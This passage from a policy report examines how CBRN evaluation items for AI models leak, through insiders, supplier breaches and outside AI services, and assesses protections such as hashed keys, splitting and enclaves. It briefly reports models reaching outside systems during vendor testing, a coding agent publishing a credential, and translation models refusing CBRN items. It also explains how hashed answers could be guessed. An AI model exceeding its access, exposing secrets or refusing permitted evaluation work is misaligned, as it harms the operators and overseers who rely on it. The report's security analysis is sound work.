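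Three of the four examples are linguists, but that is weak evidence that translators are unusually risky. Someone who looked for examples among systems administrators could reach the same conclusion about them, starting with Edward Snowden, who copied a huge number of NSA files while working for contractors.

The motives have little in common either. By their own accounts or the prosecutors', one person acted from conscience, one for love, one because she thought the public should know something, and one to finish her work. Financial trouble, which vetting examines closely, explains none of the four cases. Cleared people have to report foreign contacts like Thompson's relationship, so the rules covered this risk, but they worked only if she disclosed it.

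Leakers are hard to predict largely because they are rare. Suppose one linguist in 1,000 would leak, and vetting flags 80% of future leakers but also 5% of everyone else. Among 1,000 applicants, it would flag about 51 people, at most one of whom would leak. If officials rejected all 51, the risk among those they accepted would fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,700.

These percentages are invented, and real vetting may be much better or worse. But the example shows how vetting can be nearly useless for judging one person and still worth doing for a large workforce. Officials would wrongly reject about 50 trustworthy linguists to catch an average of 0.8 leakers, or about 62 for each leaker stopped. The supplier could replace the rejected linguists if the language were common, but might be left with nobody if it were rare. Those wrongly rejected would tend to be people with family abroad,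 who often speak the language best.

### Deterrence and prosecution

Defenders of clearance can fairly reply that it is meant to deter leaks as well as predict who will leak. Someone who has gone through months of questions and signed an agreement with the government knows that the rules are serious and that breaking them can end a career. Anyone thinking of leaking has to weigh that. The four cases can't show that clearance doesn't deter people, because there is no record of the leaks it prevented.

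It seems to work better on some people than on others. Leibowitz, Thompson and Winner had all signed agreements and leaked anyway, apparently because something else mattered more to them. The Los Alamos worker had presumably been told the rules too, but someone who thinks she is just catching up on work may not feel that a warning about espionage applies to her. Regular, specific reminders about taking files home might do more to stop someone like her than a longer investigation would.

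The legal argument is stronger, although part of it depends mainly on the material leaked rather than the leaker's clearance. Prosecutors could charge Leibowitz because the documents he leaked contained classified communications intelligence, and Winner and Thompson because theirs contained national defence information. If a fully cleared translator leaked an unclassified answer key, prosecutors would have to look to export law or some other offence.

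The clearance process does supply proof of what the person knew. A signed nondisclosure agreement and a record of briefings make it very hard to claim an honest mistake, much as the export officer's warning counted against J. Reece Roth. An evaluation contract can provide the same proof without a clearance. The translator signs a statement listing the laws that cover the items, an official goes through it with her before she opens the first file, and the government keeps the signed copy. This takes less than an hour, which is reasonable even for a twenty-hour job.

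## Leaks through suppliers' systems

Vetting a supplier's staff does little to prevent leaks through its computer systems. A project manager may share a file through a link that anyone can open, or an intruder may steal a password and copy the archive. In both cases, the supplier's staff don't mean to disclose anything, unlike the linguists who leaked documents on purpose.

No CBRN evaluation items are publicly known to have leaked from an AI supplier, but that is only weak evidence that none have. Breach-notice laws mostly protect personal data, which an answer key doesn't contain, so a supplier that lost one would often have no legal duty to tell the public. It would also have a good reason to stay quiet, since people who heard about the leak would know what to look for. The best evidence therefore comes from suppliers that held other sensitive material for AI companies, and from two US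 government systems that held information on biological and chemical defences.

### An open link: Scale AI

Scale AI, which built the Korean benchmark, also prepares training data for AI developers. In 2025 it kept instruction manuals, training data and other project files for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs. Anyone with the link could open them, and in some cases edit them. Nobody has said publicly how long the files were exposed. Business Insider reporters found them and reviewed thousands of pages across 85 documents, including at least seven confidential manuals for Google, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. Scale AI then turned off public sharing and began an investigation.

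The reporters got in, but nobody knows whether anyone hostile did. It would be hard to find out, because Google Docs doesn't record the names of people who open a document through a public link.

There are no reports of CBRN items among the open files. The links were probably left open because that is the quickest way to share a document with hundreds of freelancers who have no company account. A supplier with evaluation graders in ten countries will be tempted to do the same. Some of the files were marked "confidential", but anyone with the link could still open them.

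Editing rights create a second danger, because someone who can change a rubric can make graders mark a dangerous response as harmless. The government would then get a wrong score even if no document leaked.

### Poisoned software: Mercor

Mercor, a San Francisco company, hires doctors, engineers and other experts to write and grade training data for AI developers, including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its work closely resembles a CBRN supplier's. It held material from its clients' projects as well as its contractors' personal records.

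The attackers reached it indirectly, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). A group called TeamPCP first tampered with Trivy, a program that checks software for security flaws, and used it to steal a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials. LiteLLM is a free software library that lets a program send requests to many companies' AI models. In late March 2026, the group published two versions of LiteLLM with hidden code. On any computer that installed them, the code collected access keys and other secrets and sent them to the attackers.

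The poisoned versions stayed online for about 40 minutes before someone identified them. That was long enough for them to spread, because many companies' systems install the newest version automatically. A company that rebuilt its software once a day, at a random time, had about a 3% chance of doing so in that window, and one that rebuilt it every hour had a 67% chance. People were downloading LiteLLM 97 million times a month, or about 90,000 times in an average 40 minutes, though many of those downloads would have been older versions. The danger outlasted those 40 minutes because a stolen key works until somebody replaces it.

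Mercor brought in forensic experts. Meta paused its work with the company indefinitely. OpenAI kept working with Mercor but began checking whether the attackers had accessed OpenAI's training data.

TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) reports that Mercor confirmed the LiteLLM attack had affected it and said it had contained the problem. The hackers claimed to have taken more than four terabytes of data. According to them and to court filings, it included source code, a user database, and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. The Next Web wrote that Mercor had found about four terabytes exposed, but TechRepublic reported that the company hadn't validated the hackers' figure. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the hackers got any client's training methods, which was Meta's main worry.

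LiteLLM is meant for users such as an evaluator that sends the same question to a dozen models. Such an evaluator could have installed the bad version without making any mistake that its own staff would recognise.

Mercor faces at least seven class actions over a data breach, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*, an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents. The exposed data reportedly included screenshots of contractors' computers. Annotation firms use software that takes these screenshots to check that freelancers are working. On a CBRN project, that software would capture rubrics throughout the day and store the screenshots somewhere the project's deletion plan might not cover. Identity documents are also sensitive because they could help an attacker work out which scientists to approach.

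### One leak helps the next: Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 40 companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it thought too good at finding security flaws for general release. Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private group on the chat service Discord also got access. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises how they did it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and had some access through that job. The group then guessed the model's online location from details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor.

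The group reportedly got in on the day Anthropic announced the model, and it was still using the model when Bloomberg published its story later that month. It isn't clear whether Anthropic had noticed before then. The company confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. The details about the contractor's role and the use of Mercor's data come from Bloomberg, which also reported that the group hadn't used the model for cyberattacks.

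The group didn't take any test items. But a firm that tests a model before its release may have access to a version with the usual safeguards switched off, as the researchers did in the 2026 laboratory trial with novices. If outsiders gained that access, it could be worse than a leaked set of questions, because they could ask the model new questions.

Material or access can also leak through the model under test. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, models reached outside systems in 2026 in incidents that involved a testing vendor's environments.

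### Stolen keys: Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. It held their account details, some of their datasets, and secret keys used by their software. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that on 6 October 2026 the company discovered an intruder using its internal credentials. The intruder had reached the settings of customers' evaluation jobs, which are automated tests of AI models, and found keys stored there. On 24 October the intruder got in again, through a cloud company that hosted some of Fireworks' development machines. Fireworks hasn't said how it lost the first credentials.

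Three customers have traced losses of their own to Fireworks. One of them, Uber, had set up cloud storage for Fireworks that contained drivers' licence details. On 7 October someone used Fireworks' valid credentials to read those details, and Uber's alerts didn't go off. Fireworks told Uber two days later, and Uber cut the connection. *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that Uber's filings with US states so far cover nearly 7,900 people.

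The maker of Cursor, a coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to stored records of what Cursor's coding agents had done. The records contained other credentials that nobody had removed, and one of these, a password, led to a tampered extension on Cursor's marketplace. The extension was available for about 11 hours on 29 October, and the damage spread to people who had never dealt with Fireworks.

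The workplace software company Notion had used Fireworks to sort its customers' AI chats. According to Notion's notice, *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks reported on 2 November that intruders had taken a small set of data, which Notion found to be artificial test data. Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks by the next morning and, a day later, deleted everything it had stored there. On 6 November Fireworks warned that customer data might be involved after all, and two days later it confirmed that some was, including chat transcripts. The incident affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces.

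For Notion, losing the test data was the harmless part. For a CBRN evaluator it could be the worst part.

All three companies blame Fireworks, but none has confirmed that a single intrusion caused all three losses. The motive also limits what the case can show. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators linked the attack to a criminal group that wanted money. Fireworks connected it to a wider trade in stolen access to AI models. Such thieves might ignore a rubric on laboratory technique but still sell the archive containing it to someone interested in it.

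The first reports were also too optimistic. In October, Fireworks had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' datasets, but by 9 November it knew that some had been taken. A government whose supplier reports no evidence of access should assume, until the investigation is over, that its items have been taken.

### Bait in two million prompts

The security company Dragos measured how often outsiders read what people send to AI services. From July to November 2026, its team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used ones. Each prompt contained a unique web link and working keys to empty cloud accounts. If a person or program opened the link or tried a key, the team knew that prompt had been read. Moore announced the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026).

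Dragos found intruders in three companies that host AI models, none of which knew until Dragos told them (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). The earliest theft dated from mid-July. In the largest case, the thieves took every prompt that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred keys, and tried some of the keys within hours. The hosts were handling real customers' requests at the same time, so the thieves almost certainly copied those too.

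OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many hosts, acted three days after the report. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that it had dropped three hosts and notified customers who might have been affected. The company also withdrew "zero data retention" status from 125 connections to models. This status is supposed to mean that the host doesn't routinely store a prompt after answering it. OpenRouter itself had not been hacked. It plans to repeat the tests regularly.

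Some prompts leaked without a break-in. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), an article on the news site anoni.net, describes a marketplace where requests go to the cheapest reseller. A reseller who turned on logging could read and keep everything. The resellers Dragos traced appeared to be individuals working from home internet connections.

Dragos also found that one Chinese AI lab's systems had opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or zero retention. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, later explained that its security monitoring had been extracting links from some requests and visiting them. It switched the system off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the stored links. MiniMax found no sign that outsiders had seen the prompts or responses, apart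 from the visits to the links. The explanation is plausible, but it means software was reading text that customers had asked the company not to keep.

This evidence is the most relevant, because an evaluator's questions reach a model the same way Dragos's prompts did. It probably understates the problem, since bait reveals a theft only if the thief uses it, and someone who copied an answer key to read it would have no reason to try a cloud password.

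Dragos chose which services to test, so the test doesn't give a leak rate. A government can also avoid the resellers by dealing directly with a large developer, which Dragos considers the least exposed way to use an outside service. But Dragos's team also saw large US providers visit links after a request. Special security modes don't fully remove the risk either. NEAR AI admitted in its *Security Incident Report* (2026) that an intruder could have watched requests on one of its servers on 8 November, including some in its confidential mode.

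### A leftover copy: Together AI

Together AI, another company that hosts models, had saved samples of customers' prompts, mostly from four days in June and July 2026, to test its software. It kept them in a private online store, separate from its main service. One of the company's AI coding agents then put a credential for that store into public code, and a stranger used it to download the samples, according to *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026).

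It isn't clear how long the credential was public. The stolen samples included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted. The company withdrew the published credential and disclosed the leak on 21 November, four months after the last of those four days.

Engineers often make copies like these for good reasons, and the people who promised to keep the customer's data safe may never hear about them. In an evaluation, an engineer might save a trial run of 50 questions to check the grading software. When the project ends, the supplier can truthfully report that it has deleted the master set while those 50 questions are still on a test server.

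### Pasting into AI and translation services

Staff can also send an item to an outside service without telling anyone. In September 2017 the Norwegian broadcaster NRK reported that Google searches were turning up text that employees of the oil company Statoil had entered into Translate.com, a free translation website. The text included dismissal letters, contracts and passwords. The website had been sharing text with volunteers to improve its translations.

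Officials also upload sensitive documents to suppliers' systems. Politico reported in January 2026 that the acting head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US government networks, had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in summer 2025. The documents were unclassified but for official use only. He had special permission to use the tool. Automated alerts picked up the uploads, and the Department of Homeland Security reviewed whether they had done any harm.

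A freelance translator's home computer has no such alerts. The translator may have a strong reason to paste the text into a translation service, because it cuts an hour's work to ten minutes of corrections and a client who pays by the task won't notice. At an invented rate of only one paste per 1,000 exposures, the earlier example's 12,000 person-item exposures would leave 12 items with outside companies.

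*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* compares two governments' rules on what staff may enter into AI services. Hong Kong's guide of July 2026 tells government staff not to put classified or personal data into public AI services. Taiwan's 2023 guidelines for its Executive Yuan, the government's executive branch, also forbid information that officials haven't yet cleared for release. Taiwan does allow closed models on the government's own premises, depending on how the material is classified, once officials have confirmed that the system is secure.

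The Taiwanese wording would cover an unclassified evaluation rubric about an unlisted organism, but the Hong Kong wording might not, because the rubric is neither classified nor personal data. Both rules apply to government staff but not to a supplier's freelancers.

### Two US government systems

BioWatch is a US programme that samples the air in more than 30 cities for signs of a biological attack. A contractor ran a website for it that held test results, response plans, the locations of some samplers, and a list of the agents the system could detect. The site was outside the government's protected network and had weak security.

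The Los Angeles Times reported in August 2019 that the material had been there for more than ten years. A security manager at the Department of Homeland Security had raised the alarm in 2016, and an audit early the next year found serious flaws, including weak encryption. By the time the article appeared, the department had closed the site and moved the data behind a government firewall. Officials didn't know whether anyone had ever exploited the flaws.

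BioWatch is the closest of these cases in subject to CBRN evaluation content. A list of what a detector can find also shows what it can't, much as a threat model shows where defences are weak. The case also shows that a fault can go unfixed after it is found. Managers disagreed about how serious the problem was, and the site stayed online for about two years after the audit.

The second system, CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool, held chemical plants' security plans and reports on their weak points, along with details of people the plants had submitted for terrorism checks. In January 2024 an intruder got in through a flaw in a remote-access device made by Ivanti, and came back several times over two days. CISA noticed on 26 January and took the system offline. In June it told plants that the intruder might have seen their data.

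The break-in is confirmed, but CISA found no evidence that the intruder took anything. Chemical security plans may still have been lost, though CISA had encrypted the data and the intruder couldn't access the keys.

CISA must have known about the danger, because four days before the intrusion began it had ordered other agencies to deal with flaws in the same product. The programme behind the tool had lapsed six months earlier, but the system still held the plants' reports. One argument for keeping them was that Congress might renew the programme. Evaluators make the same choice when they keep retired questions in case they want them later.

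### What would have stopped them

| Leak | Control most likely to have stopped it | Where that control falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI's documents | A company-wide block on public links | People can still download a file and email it |
| Mercor | Waiting a few days before installing new software versions | It delays security fixes too |
| Claude Mythos Preview | A check on each user's identity at the model itself | A contractor can still misuse their own login |
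| Fireworks' customers | Keys that expire quickly and work only from the supplier's known computers | An intruder on those computers can still use them |
| Hosts in Dragos's test | Running the model on the evaluator's own machines | Closed models aren't available that way |
| Together AI | Deleting test samples as soon as the test is over | Someone has to know that the copy exists |
| Pasted text | Computers that can reach only approved services | It doesn't stop someone from retyping a text on a phone |
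| BioWatch | Moving the data when the first warning came | It depends on managers accepting the warning |
| Chemical security tool | Disconnecting the device once its flaws were known | Staff lose remote access |

The Mercor and CISA cases support opposite advice on how quickly to install updates. Waiting a week to install new software would have avoided the poisoned LiteLLM release, but waiting a week to fix a known flaw gives intruders time to exploit it. A supplier can address both risks by delaying ordinary updates and having one person check each day for urgent security fixes. A small biosecurity nonprofit may not have anyone free to do that.

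Alarms for large transfers would be little use because evaluation sets are small. If an item with its rubric takes up 10 kilobytes, a set of 400 comes to four megabytes, which is smaller than many photographs and about a millionth of what the hackers claimed to have taken from Mercor. A log of who opened each file is more useful, provided somebody reviews it.

A government could copy Dragos's method by hiding decoy keys among a supplier's files. If a thief had an independent 10% chance of trying each of 20 decoys, the chance of at least one alarm would be about 88% (1 − 0.9^20). But a thief will probably try many or none, and one who wants the biological content may well try none. The alarm would come after the theft, so decoys could shorten a leak like the one that began in July but not prevent it.

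Doing the work on computers with no internet connection, kept in the supplier's office, would block most of these routes. Scientists can use them to write items, as can translators and graders for their own work. A downloadable model can run on the same isolated network if the supplier has the hardware, but questions for a closed model still have to be sent outside the office. The answer key and rubrics can stay in the office if grading also happens there, whether by people or a model.

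## Giving suppliers less to see: hashing, proxy tasks, splitting and secure computing

An isolated computer keeps most intruders out, but the translator or grader using it can still read everything on the screen. A government can reduce that exposure by changing what it gives them. The table lists the main methods, the last of which only detects leaks.

| Method | What goes in | What the supplier sees | What comes out | Where it breaks |
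|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashed answer key | Questions and scrambled answers | The questions | Right or wrong for each response | Answers that someone can guess |
| Proxy task | A harmless task | The harmless task | A measure of skill | The skill may not carry over |
| Splitting | The whole set | One part of it | The usual translations and grades | It often needs more people |
| Secure room or remote desktop | Full items | Everything on the screen | Finished work | Memory, notes and phone cameras |
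| Confidential computing | An encrypted model and encrypted questions | Its own material and the agreed results | Responses or scores | Flaws in the chips or software |
| In-house AI model | Full items | A sample, or nothing | Draft translations and grades | Errors that nobody reads |
| Canary or watermark | Marked copies | Everything | Evidence of a leak | Paraphrase and retyping |

### Hashed answer keys

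A well-run website doesn't store its users' passwords. It stores a *hash* of each one, a string of characters that a computer calculates from the text. The same text always gives the same hash, but nobody has a practical way to work backwards from the hash to the text. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposed protecting the answers to dangerous questions in the same way. The procedure has four steps:

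1. Each expert writes questions and answers, hashes the answers, and sends the questions and hashes to an auditor.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions without the hashes. The experts answer what they can, leave the rest blank, and return hashes of their new answers.
3. The auditor drops any question that too few experts answered, or on which their hashes don't match.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions and hashes. Anyone testing a model can hash its responses and see which ones match.

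The auditor checks that the experts agree without seeing a readable answer, so an outside firm could do this job, although every expert sees nearly every question.

Hashing works only for answers with one exact form, such as a number or a standard chemical name, because changing a single character produces a completely different hash. A grader has to compare a rubric with responses in many different wordings, so hashing leaves the most hazardous rubrics unprotected. Hashing also complicates translation, because the same answer in Korean and English gives two different hashes.

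The main weakness is that an attacker can guess answers and hash each one until he finds a match. Bricman defends against this by using a deliberately slow hashing method and mixing the question into each hash. Mixing in the question, known as salting, stops the attacker from hashing a list of likely answers once and reusing the results for the whole set.

At one second per guess, a single processor would get through 10,000 possible answers in under three hours and a million in about twelve days. Bricman suggests settings that allow only about one guess a minute on one processor core, which would lengthen those times to a week and almost two years. An honest evaluator could still check 400 responses in less than seven hours. But an attacker could divide the work among 1,000 rented cores and try a million answers in about 17 hours, for roughly $830 at an assumed five cents per core-hour.

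An attacker may not need a million guesses. A multiple-choice question with four options takes at most four. For other questions, he can ask an AI model for its hundred most likely answers and test them all in under two hours, even at the slow setting. Bricman recognises this problem and argues that a model which finds the answer in a hundred tries already had some of the knowledge. That is true, but the hash lets the attacker identify which of the hundred answers is right, which he could not do before.

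Before releasing a hashed set, a government could have a strong model guess each answer 1,000 times and remove every question it gets right. But later models will guess better, and nobody can withdraw the hashes once they are published.

The questions also remain readable, so they can still draw attention to dangerous subjects. Bricman suggests mixing in less important questions, but this makes the scores harder to interpret. If only 10% of the questions are important, a model could get all of those wrong and still score 90%.

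For contracted work, it is often simpler for the supplier to send the model's responses back to the government, which marks them against an answer key kept on its own premises. Hashing is mainly useful when many outside organisations need to score models themselves, and even then a developer could lie about its score.

### Proxy tasks

A proxy task removes the dangerous content instead of hiding it. NIST asked for "peaceful proxy" tasks in both biology and chemistry, whereas DSIT promised "peaceful applications" only for the UK institute's biological research.

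The technicians and volunteers in a proxy-task study see an ordinary laboratory exercise, but its designers have to know which dangerous task it represents. A list pairing each proxy with its dangerous counterpart would show an attacker which harmless skills to practise, so only the government and a few designers should hold it.

Some capabilities are hard to test with a harmless proxy task. NIST's notice included help with evading biosecurity measures, for example, and a realistic proxy for that would probably teach people how to evade them. Proxy tasks also can't show whether a model would refuse a dangerous request, because they contain nothing it should refuse.

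It is uncertain how well results on a proxy task predict results on the dangerous task, and checking directly would require doing the dangerous task. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) suggests an indirect check, in which researchers score how similar various tasks are, then test whether results on the proxy predict results on other safe tasks that resemble it. The paper gives an R² above 0.25 on new data as an example of a pass mark, meaning that the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in results on those other tasks.

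That is a low bar for a decision about restricting a model, since up to three-quarters of the variation could remain unexplained. The final inference, from safe tasks to the dangerous one, would still be an assumption. The paper also recommends publishing the similarity scores so that other researchers can build on them, but for CBRN work that would amount to publishing the list of pairs.

Written questions are a weaker proxy for laboratory work than laboratory exercises. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that accuracy on written or computer-based tasks may not predict whether someone can complete the work in a laboratory. Two of the 2026 uplift studies support this. Zhang and colleagues estimated that access to AI models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The average score on the Virology Capabilities Test rose from 5.1%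 to 27.7%.

The laboratory trial of 153 novices, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, used five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. About 5% of the novices with AI models and 7% of those with only the internet completed the core tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. The two studies had different participants and tasks, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how much a written test overstates the danger. The trial's models were also well over a year old by December 2026, and newer ones may help more.

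British results suggest a larger effect, at least on planning. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the AI Security Institute found that non-experts with AI models were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. The institute tested whether the plans were feasible in a real laboratory. But someone who can write a workable plan may still lack the skill to carry it out.

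More informative proxies tend to be more hazardous. The research group Epoch AI considers the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative about real risk than LAB-Bench, a test of general biology research skills, or the WMDP benchmark. One reason, according to its *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, is that the virology test targets practical know-how, while WMDP's questions are textbook-like. That know-how is also what an attacker would most want from a stolen rubric.

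Sets of proxy tasks have a similar problem. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in biology, recommends both keeping information hazards low and using tasks that match the separate steps of a path to harm, so that evaluators can estimate whether a model could complete the whole path. Such a set also comes closer to being an outline for an attacker. Governments can reduce that danger by assigning each step to different people.

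### Splitting a set among people

In the earlier example, 30 people each read all 400 items, and we assumed that each person had a 0.5% chance of leaking per year. If the government split the set into four parts of 100 items and gave each part its own translator, reviewer and grader in each of the ten languages, the project would need 120 people.

| | Everyone sees everything | Set split four ways |
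|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 120 |
| Items each person sees | 400 | 100 |
| Chance of at least one leak in a year | 14% | 45% |
| Expected number of items leaked | 30 × 0.005 × 400 = 60 | 120 × 0.005 × 100 = 60 |
| Chance that every part of the set leaks | 14% | 0.04% |

Splitting makes at least one leak about three times as likely, but each leak is a quarter of the size, and the expected number of leaked items stays at 60. (This counts an item twice if two people leak it.) Any particular item is no safer than before, because 30 people still read it. If the danger lies in a few very dangerous rubrics, splitting doesn't reduce it and gives the government 90 more people to vet.

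The benefit appears only in the last row. The whole set escapes only if at least one person in each of the four groups leaks, and the chance of that is 0.14 to the fourth power, or about 0.0004. Splitting is therefore worth the extra people only where compilation is the main danger.

For most sets, dividing the items by attack stage seems better than dividing them at random, provided the people the government trusts most get the stage where attackers usually fail. If the items cover five stages of an attack with 80 items each, a random quarter will contain about 20 items on every stage, so each reader still sees an outline of the whole attack. Dividing by stage avoids this, but it gives some readers a lot of detail about one stage.

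Splitting is much more attractive when it requires no extra people. At the pace of the Korean project, one person might need ten weeks to translate 400 items. If the deadline requires four translators for each language anyway, giving each of them only 100 items adds almost no cost. Many annotation projects instead let every worker open the full queue because that is easier to manage.

A small team can also rotate its jobs. Suppose the three people for each language take turns, so that one translates an item, another reviews the translation and grades the responses, and the third never opens it. Each person then sees about 267 items instead of 400, and the expected number of leaked items falls from 60 to 40. But grading is no longer independent, because the person who grades an item has already approved its translation.

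### Secure rooms and remote desktops

Some people have to read an item in full, but the government can control where they read it. The supplier's staff can work in a secure room, where they leave their phones outside and use computers that can't send files out, so they take away only what they remember. This is practical for a translator who lives nearby, but a project in ten languages may have translators on several continents.

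A locked-down remote desktop lets translators work from elsewhere. The item stays on the government's server, and the translator's computer receives only a picture of the screen. Administrators can switch off copying, printing and downloading, and they can log every item the translator opens. When the job ends, they close the account and have no file to delete from the translator's computer. But opening a controlled rubric from abroad still counts as an export, even if the file stays on the server.

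This arrangement prevents the leftover copies and careless pasting that caused several of the leaks at AI suppliers, but it does little against a worker who means to leak. At five seconds a page, she could photograph 400 one-page items in about 33 minutes. If the system opens each item only after she has submitted her work on the previous one, photographing them all would take the whole length of the job. This limit also helps if someone steals her password.

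### Confidential computing

Testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to its developer in readable form. Evaluators could avoid this by running the model themselves, but developers rarely hand over the weights of their best models. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly. The usual safeguard is a contract that forbids the developer to keep logs, but Dragos's test showed that such promises can fail.

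Confidential computing offers a technical alternative. The test runs in an *enclave*, a protected environment in which the processor encrypts everything held in memory. The keys stay inside the chip, so the cloud company that owns the machine can't read the contents. The chip also produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how two organisations can use this to test a model without showing each other their secrets:

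1. One side rents the machine and starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. Both sides check the signed fingerprint to make sure that the enclave is running the software they agreed on.
3. The developer uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its questions, each through an encrypted connection. Both upload the code they want to run.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. If a passage is secret, its owner can black it out, and a program then checks that the hidden passage uses only approved functions that can't send data out.
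5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever they agreed should have them.

The first trial of this idea with a government institute used no secret material. In 2024, the UK institute and Anthropic ran a rehearsal with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, using GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows from a public biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the rehearsal took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. The computer ran for 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the test. Larger projects would have more code to review. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025), which cites this work, argues that routine outside testing will need simpler bureaucratic procedures as well as better technology.

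In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first such test of a closed commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, used unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute separately used private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or responses.

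The MLCommons prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and their subjects included CBRN weapons and explosives. The pilot is therefore close to what a CBRN evaluator would need. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) also suggests the method for highly sensitive tests by government bodies. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announces a research agreement on confidential evaluations and gives national security as one reason a benchmark might have to stay secret.

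The pilot's protection was weaker than its name suggests. An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud company and the chipmaker work together against the user. Here Google owned both the model and the cloud, and Trask and colleagues acknowledge that Google's services signed and verified the fingerprint. Google also couldn't easily rewrite its model to use only open-source components, so outsiders couldn't inspect all the code. AVERI knew this and accepted it. A government could reasonably ask for another company's cloud, as in the 2024 rehearsal, which used Microsoft's. The developer would then have to send its encrypted weights to a competitor's data centre.

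Someone with physical access to the machine may also be able to break the encryption. Researchers at Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a processor and its memory and can recover secret keys. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, the device works against recent Intel and AMD enclaves and can undermine the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. The 2026 pilot relied on Intel and Nvidia technology of this kind. Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't meant to resist physical attacks, so the evaluator has to rely on the data centre's guards and staff to prevent them.

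The surrounding software can fail as well. The security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems when it audited the enclaves that WhatsApp uses for AI features such as summarising messages (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). Eight were serious and could have let attackers get round the privacy protections. WhatsApp's owner, Meta, has far more security engineers than a biosecurity nonprofit does.

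Even so, an enclave is a clear improvement on sending readable questions to a developer. An attacker would need special access or an undiscovered flaw to read the questions in an enclave, whereas any engineer with access to an ordinary log file can read them there. The more immediate obstacle is scale, because the pilot's model ran on a single Nvidia chip and the largest models need many chips working together. Trask and colleagues leave that to future work.

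An enclave does not reduce what the evaluator's own suppliers see. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the responses, so they read whatever the model had produced. To keep human graders from seeing the responses, an AI grader would have to run inside the enclave and release only scores.

### Translating and grading with an in-house model

Machine translation is dangerous when it sends items to an outside company. A government can avoid this by downloading an AI model and running it on its own isolated computers. The model can then draft the translations without any supplier having to read the items. It can also grade responses against the rubric. The government could also rent a commercial model that runs in an enclave. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites a Microsoft service of this kind as a sign that the approach is becoming practical.

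The translations are good but uneven. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) used commercial models to translate seven test sets into 11 languages. Five of the sets were about safety or ordinary conversations. In the two sets whose failures they repaired, 978 of 6,820 translations (about 14%) failed at first, and only four were still missing after several rounds of repair.

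Some failures in the early trials looked like refusals. A model trained not to help with dangerous requests may decline to translate one, and CBRN items would probably provoke more refusals than most. An official who dropped the failed items without noticing that they were refusals would remove many of the most dangerous questions from the test. The government could choose a model with weaker safeguards, but it would then have to protect the model as carefully as the items.

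A translation can also pass the automatic checks and still be useless. Al Sahili and colleagues found that 1.2% of the translations they audited were still in English, which would be about five items in a set of 400. Another AI model rated 99.6% of the translations it assessed as keeping their meaning, but no bilingual person verified this. Bilingual experts rated the translations in the medical benchmark HealMed highly, yet their corrections still changed models' scores.

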